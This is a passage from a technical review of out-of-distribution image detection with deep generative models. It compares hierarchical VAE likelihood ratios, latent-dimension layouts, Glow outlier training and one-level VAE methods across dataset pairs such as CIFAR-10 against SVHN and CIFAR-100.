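| Three levels, LLR>1 | 68.4 | 97.5 |
| Three levels, LLR>2 | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| Three levels, adaptive ratio | 92.6 | 97.0 |
| Five levels, adaptive ratio | 94.2 | 98.0 |
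| Havtorn and colleagues, best | 89.1 | 98.4 |

The five-level model improves on the earlier ratio by about five points on SVHN and shows no gain on MNIST, though there was little room for one.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the training loss. Li and colleagues applied the same score, LLR>2, to their three-level model and to a plain hierarchical VAE, a Ladder VAE and BIVA. On SVHN, their model reached 93.0, while the other three ranged from 75.2 to 86.3. When the models were trained on FashionMNIST and all scored with the adaptive ratio, the new loss also helped on KMNIST's Japanese characters, with an AUROC of 95.0 against 86.5 for the best of the others.

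The results in the ELBO row are surprisingly close to chance on both tests, whereas in the plain models of Havtorn and colleagues the ELBO ranked most pairs of images in the wrong order. Perhaps the new loss removes some of the generic detail that gives simple images their advantage, but Li and colleagues do not test this.

The adaptive weights contribute much less than the loss. In the three-level model they avoid the poor result at k = 1, but always using the highest k would also have avoided it and scored slightly better. In the five-level model, the four fixed values of k gave AUROCs from 92.7 to 95.8 on SVHN, averaging 94.3. The adaptive ratio scored 94.2, about what a user would expect from choosing k at random. Once the upper latents are informative, the choice of k appears to matter little on this pair.

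The gain disappears when the two datasets are swapped. In *Resultant*, a later paper by the same lead authors, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 34.7 for the adaptive ratio when training on SVHN and using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The plain likelihood of a VAE scored 99.9, and the ratio of Havtorn and colleagues scored 64.2. With MNIST as the training set and FashionMNIST as the OOD set, the adaptive ratio scored 83.0 and the likelihood scored 99.9 again.

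Some of the SVHN gap may be due to implementation, since Havtorn and colleagues reported 93.9 for their own ratio on this pair. But a result of 34.7 means the adaptive ratio ranked most of the photographs as more familiar than the house numbers the model was trained on. The weights bias the ratio toward flagging simple images, which would produce an error in this direction.

### Dividing latent dimensions between levels

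A model can also lose information at the top because its upper latents are too small. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, keep the total number of latent dimensions fixed and vary how the levels share it. Each level is r times the size of the one below, so with a budget b and N levels, level i gets

l_i = b(1 − r)r^(i−1) / (1 − r^N)

For b = 224, N = 3 and r = 0.5, this gives 128, 64 and 32, the same layout that Havtorn et al. and Li et al. used in their CIFAR-10 models. (The paper states a budget of 228, but all four of its layouts with a constant r add up to 224.) A small r leaves the top level with very few dimensions, while an r near 1 makes the levels almost equal in size.

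Williamson and colleagues offer a proof that an optimal ratio r* exists. They assume that a level with l dimensions contributes f(l) to detection, and that the total is F(r) = Σ f(l_i). f must be continuous, stop rising once l is large enough, and approach a fixed value as l shrinks to zero. F is then continuous and bounded for r between 0 and 1. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a closed interval attains a maximum, and this is supposed to guarantee that r* exists.

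The interval in the proof includes 1 but excludes 0, so it is not closed and the theorem does not apply. For example, a function f that equals l² up to l = b and stays constant beyond meets all the stated assumptions, but F then keeps rising as r approaches 0 and never reaches its upper limit. This is harmless in practice because dimensions are whole numbers. There are only finitely many ways to divide 224 of them between three levels, so one must be at least as good as the rest. That is true without any theorem, but it doesn't help find the best layout.

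The assumption that contributions add up is a more serious problem. It implies that the order of the levels makes no difference, since F is the same for 14, 10 and 8 dimensions as for 8, 10 and 14. Williamson and colleagues tested both orders with MNIST as the training set and FashionMNIST as the OOD set. The AUROC was 98.8 with the shrinking layout and 83.7 with the growing one.

The experiments are more useful than the proof. Williamson and colleagues trained models with r = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, along with five layouts that do not shrink steadily, and scored them with the ratio at k = 2. For CIFAR-10, the AUROCs and their standard deviations include:

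| Layout | r | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202, 20, 2 | 0.1 | 31.0 ± 3.3 | 70.4 ± 1.7 |
| 170, 43, 11 | 0.25 | 88.0 ± 5.9 | 96.5 ± 1.3 |
| 128, 64, 32 | 0.5 | 87.3 ± 12.7 | 93.1 ± 1.4 |
| 97, 73, 54 | 0.75 | 84.6 ± 8.5 | 85.8 ± 4.8 |
| 91, 42, 91 | none | 87.1 ± 1.4 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |

The best ratio, 0.25, improves on the usual layout by 3.4 points on CelebA. On SVHN the gain is 0.7 points, far smaller than the variation between runs, and a layout that narrows and then widens again does almost as well with much less variation.

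The score fails most clearly at r = 0.1, where the top level has only two numbers. It ranks most house numbers as more familiar than the photographs, much as the collapsed latent did in the one-pixel example. A large top level doesn't guarantee good detection either, since a layout of 56, 80 and 98 scored 26.3 on SVHN.

With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, a ratio of 0.75 gave the best result, 94.8, compared with 91.7 for the latent dimensions of 8, 16 and 8 that Havtorn and colleagues used. Havtorn and colleagues reported a higher figure, 98.4, but Williamson and colleagues used a different pixel distribution for greyscale images. With MNIST as the training set, a ratio of 0.5 was best, with a nearly perfect 99.9 on FashionMNIST.

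It is also doubtful whether the budget was fixed. The 128 and 64 in the original CIFAR-10 model are channels on grids of 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, and only the 32 at the top is a plain vector. Williamson and colleagues say they kept the original parameterisation. If that includes the grids, the usual layout has 36,896 latent dimensions, compared with 46,283 for r = 0.25 and 52,994 for r = 0.1. Changing r would then change the size of the latent space as well as how it is divided among the levels.

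### Choosing the ratio without unfamiliar images

Williamson and colleagues chose r* using detection results on the same OOD datasets they report, and they acknowledge that it has to be found by experiment for each training set. Their best values, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, cover most of the range they searched, so there is no sensible default. For FashionMNIST the best value was the largest they tried, and a finer search might have found a different value.

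Mutual information can be estimated from training images alone, but it does not identify r*. The estimated information in the top latent rose with r on every training set, but detection was best at r = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and r = 0.5 on MNIST. A low estimate might still indicate poor detection, because r = 0.1 had the lowest estimate and the worst detection of the four ratios on all three training sets.

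A user with one set of unfamiliar images could tune r on it and hope that the choice carries over to others. There is some support for this, since for each training set the same ratio had the best or tied-for-best AUROC across the OOD sets. For CIFAR-10, though, there were only two OOD sets, and three of the ratios had nearly the same AUROC on one of them. The search is also slow, because each CIFAR-10 model took over 200 hours to train on one GTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so trying four ratios once takes more than a month.

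## New object classes in similar images

Every strong result so far comes from a far-distribution test, usually CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) doubt that such tests are very informative about practical use, since low-level statistics alone can separate the datasets. They argue that a detector attached to an object-recognition system should flag new kinds of objects but not changes in camera or compression settings.

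Testing CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 comes closer to meeting this requirement. Both datasets consist of 32 × 32 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and they have no classes in common. CIFAR-10 has cats and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has tigers and pickup trucks.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also very similar at the pixel level. When Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow on Tiny Images, it encoded CIFAR-10 at 3.41 bits per dimension and CIFAR-100 at 3.43, a difference of about 60 bits per image. SVHN, at 2.34, differs from CIFAR-10 by about 3,300 bits per image. Smoothness therefore helps a detector very little in separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

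The same measurements show that little of Glow's likelihood depends on CIFAR-10's ten classes. A Glow trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 3.40 bits per dimension on its test images, 0.01 better than the general model. Fine-tuning the general model on CIFAR-10 gave 3.36, an improvement of 0.05, or about 150 bits out of roughly 10,500 per image. That improvement includes anything the model learned about the dataset's typical colours and backgrounds as well as its objects.

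### The last scale and the ratio

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested their Glow models in both directions. The table gives AUROC without the outlier loss:

| Score | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole likelihood | 51.7 | 49.2 | 100.9 |
| Corrected with PNG file size | 57.3 | 44.1 | 101.4 |
| Last scale | 60.0 | not reported | |
| Ratio to a general Glow | 66.8 | 52.8 | 119.6 |

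The sum of the two AUROCs shows how much a score depends on the training set. If a score gave each image the same value whichever of the two datasets the model was trained on, it would rank each pair of images correctly in one direction and wrongly in the other, and the AUROCs would add up to exactly 100. The sums for the whole likelihood and the PNG correction are both very close to 100. The PNG correction's 57.3 is therefore not evidence that it recognises new objects, since it tends to rate CIFAR-100 images as more unusual even when the model was trained on them.

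The ratio depends on the training set, but it ranks barely more than half of the pairs correctly when CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset. Nearly all of its success comes from the reverse case, where CIFAR-100 is the unfamiliar dataset.

The last scale's AUROC of 60.0 on CIFAR-100 is better than the earlier scales' 50.7 and 53.5, but it is of little practical use. If the scores of both datasets are roughly normal with equal spread, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images also flags about 69 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Using the ratio instead would lower this to about 59 per cent. The last-scale score reached 92.9 on SVHN, so most of its success there must come from something other than a general ability to recognise new classes.

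Combining the two methods by subtracting the general model's last-scale score raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 60.0 to 66.1, almost as high as the full ratio, although it lowered AUROC in the far-distribution tests on SVHN and LSUN. This suggests that the last scale still contains variation that the two datasets share, such as differences in background or overall colour, and that the general model helps to remove it. The extra noise from the general model apparently matters less here.

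Schirrmeister and colleagues also scored 120,000 Tiny Images with the CIFAR-10 model and inspected the twelve images scored as most familiar by each method. The whole likelihood favoured images of constant colour. The ratio favoured bluish images, some of which showed birds or planes, two of CIFAR-10's classes. The last-scale selection was more varied and harder to interpret. Twelve images are weak evidence, but the bluish images suggest that even the ratio depends partly on colour.

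### Training against auxiliary images

The outlier loss changes the results much more than the choice of level does. While the CIFAR-10 model p trains on familiar images in the usual way, it also receives images x from Tiny Images, on which it is penalised by

L_out = −λ log σ( [log r(x) − log p(x)] / T )

Here r is the general Glow, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss treats the likelihood ratio as the output of a classifier that should assign x to the general dataset. It decreases as the likelihood of x under p falls relative to its likelihood under r.

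The temperature T is needed because log-likelihoods of whole images often differ by hundreds or thousands of nats. Without it, a difference of 10 nats would bring the sigmoid to 0.99995, and the loss would have almost no further effect. Schirrmeister and colleagues chose T = 1,000 and the weight λ = 6,000 after a brief manual search on CIFAR-10.

Differentiating the loss shows how strongly it pushes log p(x) down:

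∂L_out/∂log p(x) = (λ/T) σ( [log p(x) − log r(x)] / T )

With these settings, the gradient is 3 when p and r assign an image the same log-likelihood. It drops to about 0.3 when p's log-likelihood is 3,000 nats lower than r's, or about 1.4 bits per dimension. Training therefore concentrates on auxiliary images to which the CIFAR-10 model still assigns a relatively high likelihood. Some other images have likelihoods so low that their log-likelihood is computed as minus infinity, and the training code has to drop them from the batch.

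Schirrmeister and colleagues compared this loss with an earlier margin loss, which asks for a fixed gap between the likelihoods of familiar and auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were:

| Score | No auxiliary loss | Margin loss | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole likelihood | 51.7 | 72.3 | 84.9 |
| Last scale | 60.0 | 71.7 | 85.4 |
| Ratio to a general Glow | 66.8 | 71.1 | 84.5 |

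The outlier loss raises the whole likelihood's detection score by 33 points. With that loss, switching to the last scale adds only half a point, less than the standard deviation of 0.7 between training runs. The 85.4 therefore results from training against auxiliary images and is little evidence for scoring the upper level. The same happens on SVHN, where the outlier loss raises the whole likelihood's score from 8.8 to 95.5 and the last scale reaches 96.4.

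Training the general model against CIFAR-10 images as well gives 86.8, the best result without class labels. Both models in the ratio have then learned to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, much as a classifier would.

An ordinary classifier does slightly better than the generative methods on CIFAR-100. In their supplement, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a standard image classifier, to distinguish CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images without class labels. It scored 89 on CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, it scored 70, compared with 63 for the best generative method. The generative methods did better on SVHN, scoring 99 against the classifier's 93. But if auxiliary images are available, this comparison gives no reason to model the density of the images to recognise new object classes.

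In the reverse direction, with CIFAR-100 as the training set, the last scale reaches only 61.9 even with the outlier loss. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and, as Schirrmeister and colleagues note, is the training set most similar to Tiny Images. Training a model to accept tigers, buses and tulips but reject general photographs does little to teach it to reject a cat or a truck. The results for the two directions now sum to 147.3, so the score clearly depends on its training set, but detection still varies greatly with which dataset is familiar.

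Class labels help somewhat. Schirrmeister and colleagues gave each class its own Gaussian in Glow's latent space and used images from the other classes as additional outliers. This raised the last scale's score to 88.3 on CIFAR-100 and to 67.0 with the datasets reversed. A classifier trained with class labels and auxiliary outliers scored 93.3 and 75.7. It flags images when its predictions are uncertain.

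### Whether the new classes were really new

Tiny Images is an awkward choice of auxiliary data for this test because CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection. Schirrmeister and colleagues used a random subset of one million images and apparently left the CIFAR images in. The subset should contain about 750 of CIFAR-100's 60,000 images, including about 125 of the 10,000 test images. They write in the supplement that including or excluding these images makes little difference, but that passage is about bits per dimension, and they give no separate AUROC. The classifier that scored 93.3 comes from earlier work that excluded the CIFAR images from its auxiliary set.

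The duplicates themselves can't explain the result. They would make up about 1.25 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test set, and even if the model ranked all of them perfectly, AUROC would rise by only about 0.2 points.

A bigger concern is that removing the duplicates leaves other images of the same kinds of object. Tiny Images presumably contains many pictures of tigers and tulips that never became part of CIFAR-100. If so, the model has been trained to give low likelihoods to examples of the supposedly new classes. The test still measures whether it can separate these classes from CIFAR-10 without labels identifying them, but that is easier than recognising a kind of object absent from both training sets.

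Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested the outlier-trained models on Tiny ImageNet, the other common near-distribution dataset for CIFAR-10. The last scale scored 90.7, higher than on CIFAR-100. This is odd for a detector of new object classes because, as Ahmed and Courville point out, Tiny ImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that responded only to object class would classify those images as familiar. The higher score may therefore come partly from how Tiny ImageNet's photographs were selected and resized.

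### Hierarchical VAEs on the same pair

Havtorn and colleagues did not report LLR>k results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and the main text of the 2022 paper that introduced the adaptive ratio does not include this pair either. Two later papers that evaluate similar scores also omit it. In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues tested LLR>k and the adaptive ratio on ten other ordered pairs of datasets, some of which included CIFAR-100. Williamson and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on SVHN and CelebA instead.

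Williamson and colleagues argue that the division of latent dimensions between levels matters most in near-distribution tests. They reason that these tests require the model to retain more information, whereas many layouts work well enough for datasets that are easy to separate. This is plausible, but tests on SVHN and CelebA can't show whether it holds for new objects in photographs that otherwise resemble CIFAR-10.

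The definition of LLR>k gives some reason to expect a modest result. If the few top-level latents of a CIFAR-10 model describe cats as poorly as tigers, the two will get similar scores. Training those latents to be more informative could widen the difference, but only a test on this pair would show by how much.

The closest available results come from an ordinary VAE with a single latent vector. Its likelihood scored 52.9 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, about the same as Glow's. Li and colleagues then applied two corrections separately.

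One of them, the post-hoc prior, tests whether the latents themselves are unusual, which LLR>k does not do. After training, a second network learns the distribution q̂(z) of the latents that the encoder produces for the training images. This distribution replaces the standard Gaussian prior in the ELBO:

PHP(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖q̂(z))

An image now loses likelihood if its latents fall in a region where those of the training images rarely fall, even when that region is typical under the Gaussian prior. AUROC rose to 55.0, and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the unfamiliar images fell from 77 to 70 per cent. The other correction, which adjusts the likelihood for the complexity of the image, reached an AUROC of 54.7. Li and colleagues report results for the two corrections combined on many other datasets but not on this pair.

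Another of their experiments removes differences in entropy completely. They turned the test images upside down and treated them as OOD. Flipping only rearranges the pixels, so the flipped dataset has exactly the same entropy as the original. By Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity, any difference in average log-likelihood must then come from the divergence between the images and the model. The AUROCs were:

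| Training set | Likelihood | Post-hoc prior |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.2 | 85.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 69.5 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 53.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood does not distinguish upright images from upside-down ones. Entropy alone therefore can't explain the failure on new object classes, since this model has learned too little about the overall arrangement of its training images to detect even that change. The likelihood separates upright from upside-down images much better for faces and clothing, probably because those images are nearly all aligned the same way. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles appear at many angles and against varied backgrounds.

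These results are for a small VAE with one level, and a hierarchical model might represent CIFAR-10's objects better. The flip test would be an easy way to find out, since it requires no new data and excludes most of the low-level differences that complicate tests on other datasets.

### Holding out a class

Ahmed and Courville propose a stricter test than CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They remove one class from a dataset, train on the rest and measure how well the detector recognises the missing class as unfamiliar. They repeat this for every class. Familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same dataset, so any quirks in how the photographs were collected affect both. Repeating the test also makes it less likely that one convenient choice of unfamiliar classes determines the result.

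Ahmed and Courville recommend this test for CIFAR-10 and for STL-10, another dataset with ten object classes. For finer distinctions, they assembled five groups of related classes from ImageNet: 12 kinds of hound, 10 of car, 9 of snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus. A detector might be trained on five kinds of spider, for example, and then have to recognise a black widow as new. They consider this much harder but closer to real uses, such as finding undiscovered species in photographs that naturalists upload.

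A held-out class can still differ from the others in its low-level statistics. Photographs of planes often show a large area of smooth sky, so a model trained on the other nine classes might well assign them an especially high whole likelihood. Results for each class are therefore more informative than an average, because good results on the other classes could hide an inversion on one.

Ahmed and Courville also replace AUROC with average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags. Average precision adds up the precision at successive thresholds, weighting each by the increase in recall:

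AP = Σ precision_k × (recall_k − recall_{k−1})

The two measures can give very different impressions of a detector when unfamiliar images are rare. Holding out one CIFAR-10 class leaves 9,000 familiar test images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If a detector has an AUROC of 85.4 and, as before, we assume normal scores with equal spread, a threshold that catches 800 of the unfamiliar images also flags about 2,300 familiar ones. Only about 26 per cent of its alarms are then correct. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, the AUROC would still be 85.4, but 76 per cent of alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

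Their experiments use classifiers, so they do not show how well the last-scale score or LLR>k would perform. One finding may still be relevant to generative models. When they also trained the classifier to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy on the original classes rose from 95.9 to 96.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.5 to 89.0 per cent on STL-10, and detection of held-out classes improved too. Predicting rotation requires the network to learn which way up objects normally are, which the VAE in the flip test had failed to learn from CIFAR-10.

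Ahmed and Courville compared three held-out classes from each dataset and found no correlation between a classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes and its average precision in detecting the missing one. A network can classify well using texture or colour if those are enough to separate the classes it knows. They give the example of a training set with only one furry animal. A classifier could learn to recognise that animal by its fur and ignore its shape, and it would then mistake any other furry animal for it.

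They also question whether a generative model can detect semantic novelty when its intended use isn't specified. A bed in a kitchen is unusual for scene classification, but an object recognition system should still identify the bed. The upper levels of a VAE or flow may represent a photograph's setting, pose and colour scheme as well as the object in it. The training objective doesn't prioritise the object's class, so an unusual setting can lower a high-level score just as a new object can.

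Medical imaging offers a natural version of the held-out test, in which the scanner stays the same and the disease is new. Ahmed and Courville give recognizing unknown pathologies as one of their motivating examples. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested new types of imaging instead. They trained on brain scans from one type of magnetic resonance imaging and treated three other types as OOD. The last scale scored 59.2 and the whole likelihood 53.3. A ratio to the Glow trained on Tiny Images reached 68.3, and a ratio to one trained on all four types of scan reached 78.3. They had not expected the last scale to do as well here as on photographs, because the type of object did not define the outliers.

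## Later tests on more pairs of datasets

Most of the evidence for the hierarchical VAE scores comes from two pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST, in which the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones. In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues also tested models trained on CIFAR-10 against less simple images: the faces of CelebA and LFWPeople, the scenes of Places365 and the flowers of Flower102. CIFAR-10 has no class for faces, scenes or flowers, so a detector of unfamiliar content should easily flag these images.

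They scored four kinds of three-level model with their adaptive ratio. The last row of the table gives the plain likelihood of a VAE with one level, which Li and colleagues measured later for *Resultant*. All entries are AUROCs:

| Model and score | CelebA | Places365 | Flower102 | LFWPeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hierarchical VAE, adaptive ratio | 39.8 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Ladder VAE, adaptive ratio | 53.1 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
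| BIVA, adaptive ratio | 70.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 75.2 |
| Informative loss, adaptive ratio | 72.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 83.0 |
| One-level VAE, likelihood | 57.2 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 64.1 |

The plain hierarchical VAE does worse than chance on all four datasets. At the threshold that detects 80 per cent of the unfamiliar images, it also flags at least 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The informative loss gives the best results among the hierarchical models, but its scores are far below the 92.6 it reached on SVHN. It averages 70.5 over the four datasets, about nine points above the average for the one-level VAE's likelihood, but does worse than that likelihood on flowers.

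The two face datasets also give different results, 72.1 and 83.0, although both show faces, which are missing from CIFAR-10. Differences in cropping, background or image quality presumably explain some of the gap.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the other models, because Li and colleagues scored them all with a ratio designed for their own method. This isolates the effect of the training loss but doesn't show how well each of the other models does with its own score. *Resultant* lists 67.1 on CelebA for the ratio of Havtorn and colleagues, much better than the 39.8 in the table.

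On greyscale images, with FashionMNIST as the training set, the informative model's gain over the likelihood of the one-level VAE was large only on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, where the score rose from 60.0 to 95.0. The likelihood already scored well on the other two datasets, so the gains there were smaller, from 94.1 to 99.7 on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and from 99.9 to 100 on Omniglot.

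### Pairs on which the likelihood already works

In *Resultant*, Li and colleagues argue that a new score should at least match the likelihood wherever the likelihood already works. They call this property incremental effectiveness. To test it, they took five pairs on which the likelihood ranks most images in the wrong order, then swapped the training and OOD datasets in each pair. The next table averages their AUROCs separately for the two usual tests and the other eight:

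| Score | Two usual tests | Other eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a one-level VAE | 24.2 | 60.5 |
| Ratio of Havtorn and colleagues | 93.8 | 60.2 |
| Adaptive ratio | 96.1 | 62.1 |
| Likelihood regret | 91.1 | 71.9 |
| Input complexity with PNG | 87.4 | 77.8 |
| *Resultant* | 96.9 | 85.6 |

On the eight additional tests, the two hierarchical ratios have almost no advantage over the plain likelihood on average. Both improve on it in five tests, but they do so much worse on the models trained on SVHN and MNIST that the gains nearly cancel. Correcting the likelihood by the size of a PNG file works much better here, even though it does worse than both ratios on the usual two tests.

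Changing the training set can also remove most of the benefit, even when the OOD images stay the same. Havtorn and colleagues' ratio scores 89.1 on SVHN when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, but only 52.3 when it is trained on CIFAR-100.

Differences between training runs do not explain these losses, because the error bars for the two ratios over Li and colleagues' five runs are never larger than 2.7 points. However, some of the figures may not be new measurements. The results for both ratios on the two usual tests are identical to those published earlier. For models trained on CelebA, *Resultant* lists the ratio of Havtorn and colleagues at 40.1 on CIFAR-10 and 45.2 on CIFAR-100. The 2022 paper has the same two numbers side by side for a different training set and different OOD images. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Without these two tests, the ratio would still average less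 than the likelihood, at 66.1 against 70.5 over the remaining six.

The two papers share five authors, so *Resultant* is not an independent check, though its authors had little reason to make their earlier score look bad.

### A mistake in the analysis of the ratio

*Resultant* also defines incremental effectiveness mathematically. Let S be a score that is high for familiar images, and let G(S) be its average over familiar images minus its average over unfamiliar ones. The advantage of S over the likelihood is

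A(S) = G(S) − G(log p)

Li and colleagues insert LLR>k into this formula and obtain −G(L>k). But LLR>k is high for unfamiliar images, so its sign has to change first. With S = L>k − log p, the advantage is

A(S) = G(L>k) − 2G(log p)

In Havtorn and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, G(L>k) is 9.7 bits per dimension and G(log p) is −1.12 for k = 2. With these values, the published formula gives −9.7 and the corrected one gives 11.9. The negative result would mean that the ratio does worse than the likelihood on the pair where it helps most.

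The corrected formula also shows why the ratio does poorly when the datasets are swapped. If the likelihood already has a gap in the right direction, the gap in L>k must be more than twice as large for the ratio to have any advantage.

Even after this correction, a positive advantage does not guarantee better detection. For example, multiplying the log-likelihood by two doubles G, which makes A positive whenever the original gap was in the right direction, but it does not change how the images are ranked. The AUROCs are therefore better evidence of detection performance than the formula.

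### A remedy with one level

The detector that Li and colleagues propose instead uses a VAE with a single 200-dimensional latent vector. It adds a term for image complexity to the post-hoc prior score, PHP:

S(x) = PHP(x) + s × C(x)

The constant s is the average of −PHP over familiar images divided by their average C, so the two terms roughly cancel for a typical familiar image. To measure complexity, the method approximates the image by a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns, and counts the patterns needed to keep the error below a fixed limit. If this count is n and the reference count for the training set is n0, then

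C(x) = n/n0 when n < n0, and (2n0 − n)/n0 otherwise

C is therefore highest for images of ordinary complexity and lower for simpler or more complex ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that familiar images have a PHP of −8,000 nats and a C of 1, which makes s = 8,000 and their total score 0. A simple image with a PHP of −6,000 and half the reference count has a C of 0.5 and scores −6,000 + 0.5 × 8,000 = −2,000, so it no longer ranks above the familiar images. A complex image with a PHP of −10,000 and one and a half times the reference count also has a C of 0.5, and it scores −6,000. If C simply grew with complexity, it would be 1.5 for this image, and the score would be +2,000, higher than for the familiar images.

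The method avoids the large losses when the datasets are swapped, scoring 99.9 with SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. It is also fast, taking 14.6 milliseconds per colour image compared with 9.6 for the plain likelihood. But its results depend on how complexity is measured. With the complexity correction alone, AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST was 34.1 with the singular value decomposition, 31.1 with JPEG and 99.9 with PNG. JPEG files of FashionMNIST images are only 1.12 times as large as those of MNIST images, while PNG files are 1.92 times as large. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG did best and PNG worst.

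The method also does not outperform the hierarchical models on every dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it scores 68.3 on scenes and 76.8 on flowers, better than the informative hierarchical VAE, but 67.7 on LFWPeople, where that model scores 83.0. On traffic signs it scores 53.0, close to chance.

### Faces and scenes under a model of faces

Another set of results in *Resultant* comes closer to testing whether the scores respond to what an image shows. Li and colleagues trained models on CelebA's faces and tested them on LFWPeople, which also shows faces, and on Places365. A detector of new content should find the scenes much more unusual than the faces:

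| Score | LFWPeople | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.2 | 50.2 |
| Ratio of Havtorn and colleagues | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Adaptive ratio | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Post-hoc prior | 52.5 | 63.5 |

Under both hierarchical ratios, another collection of faces looks about as unusual as photographs of places, so the ratios are probably not detecting the subject of the image here. The post-hoc prior distinguishes the two, but only weakly. This fits the difference between the scores, since only the post-hoc prior tests whether the latents themselves are unusual. But the scores also come from different models, so the choice of score may not be the only cause.

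The ratios also detect some easier images poorly. With the CelebA models, the likelihood detects random noise perfectly, but Havtorn and colleagues' ratio scores 74.4 and the adaptive ratio 73.4.

### Three measurements from a small VAE

Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, also use no hierarchy. They argue that each term of a VAE's likelihood can reveal an unfamiliar image, but that the terms' deviations can cancel when added. For example, if familiar images have a reconstruction term of −5,000 nats and a KL penalty of 100, their ELBO is −5,100. An unfamiliar image with a reconstruction term of −4,900 and a penalty of 200 has the same ELBO, although both terms are unusual.

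Their method, LPath, therefore keeps three measurements separate:

- u, the distance between the image and its reconstruction
- v, the length of the mean vector that the encoder outputs
- w, the length of the encoder's vector of standard deviations

A standard outlier detector then learns which combinations of u, v and w are typical of the training images. The VAE is the small one that Xiao and colleagues built for likelihood regret. Huang and colleagues modified its training objective to keep the lengths for familiar images close to a constant.

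With one VAE and a detector called COPOD, LPath scores 99 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the ELBO scores 8. Havtorn and colleagues' best result on SVHN was 89.1. LPath also scores 100 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and it does not lose accuracy when either pair is swapped. A hierarchy is therefore not needed to do well on the tests that made the hierarchical scores look promising.

The advantage shrinks when the images differ less from the training set. For CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, LPath scores 61 with one VAE and 65 with two, while the ELBO scores 56. On CIFAR-100 it scores 62, slightly above the 60.0 of Glow's last scale. Huang and colleagues list no BIVA results for CIFAR-100 or the flipped images, so they do not show that small VAEs beat a hierarchy on these harder tests.

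LPath may still help explain the hierarchical ratio. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the log-density of a latent vector depends only on its length, so v measures how unusual the latents are. LLR>k largely cancels that information for the upper latents. Applying LPath's three measurements to each level of a hierarchical VAE would show whether the upper levels contain anything that a single latent vector lacks.

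### Different results on the same pair

Comparing results between papers is difficult because the baseline itself varies widely. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ELBO scored 26.8 for Havtorn and colleagues and 87 for Huang and colleagues, whose model showed little of the inversion even before any correction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) had already reported that results on the same pairs varied drastically between generative models.

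The hierarchical ratio varies as much. Williamson and colleagues, who had no part in developing the ratio, measured 93.1 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA with the usual layout of latents, while *Resultant* reports 67.1. The image preparation or the pixel distribution may explain the difference, but neither paper isolates the cause. Estimates of the variation between runs also differ. On SVHN, Williamson and colleagues found a standard deviation of 12.7 points, while the error bar in *Resultant* is 2.3.

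For SVHN against CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues list a score of 99 for BIVA. This is close to the 99.2 that Havtorn and colleagues reported for the ELBO of their plain model, but further from the 93.9 they reported for its ratio. Choosing between these detectors would require running them on the same models and the same prepared images.

Detectors that don't use hierarchical scores can also transfer poorly to new datasets. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors trained with perturbed images as artificial outliers fail on certain OOD datasets.

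### Why no score works against everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that some failures are unavoidable. Suppose a score φ gives each image one number. Unless that number alone identifies the image, there is a distribution Q, different from the distribution P of familiar images, that φ distinguishes from P no better than chance. This is true even if φ uses perfect knowledge of P.

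In the proof, Q gives each score the same probability as P does, but images with the same score occur in different proportions than under P. Familiar and unfamiliar images then have the same distribution of scores, so every threshold flags the same share of both and AUROC is 50.

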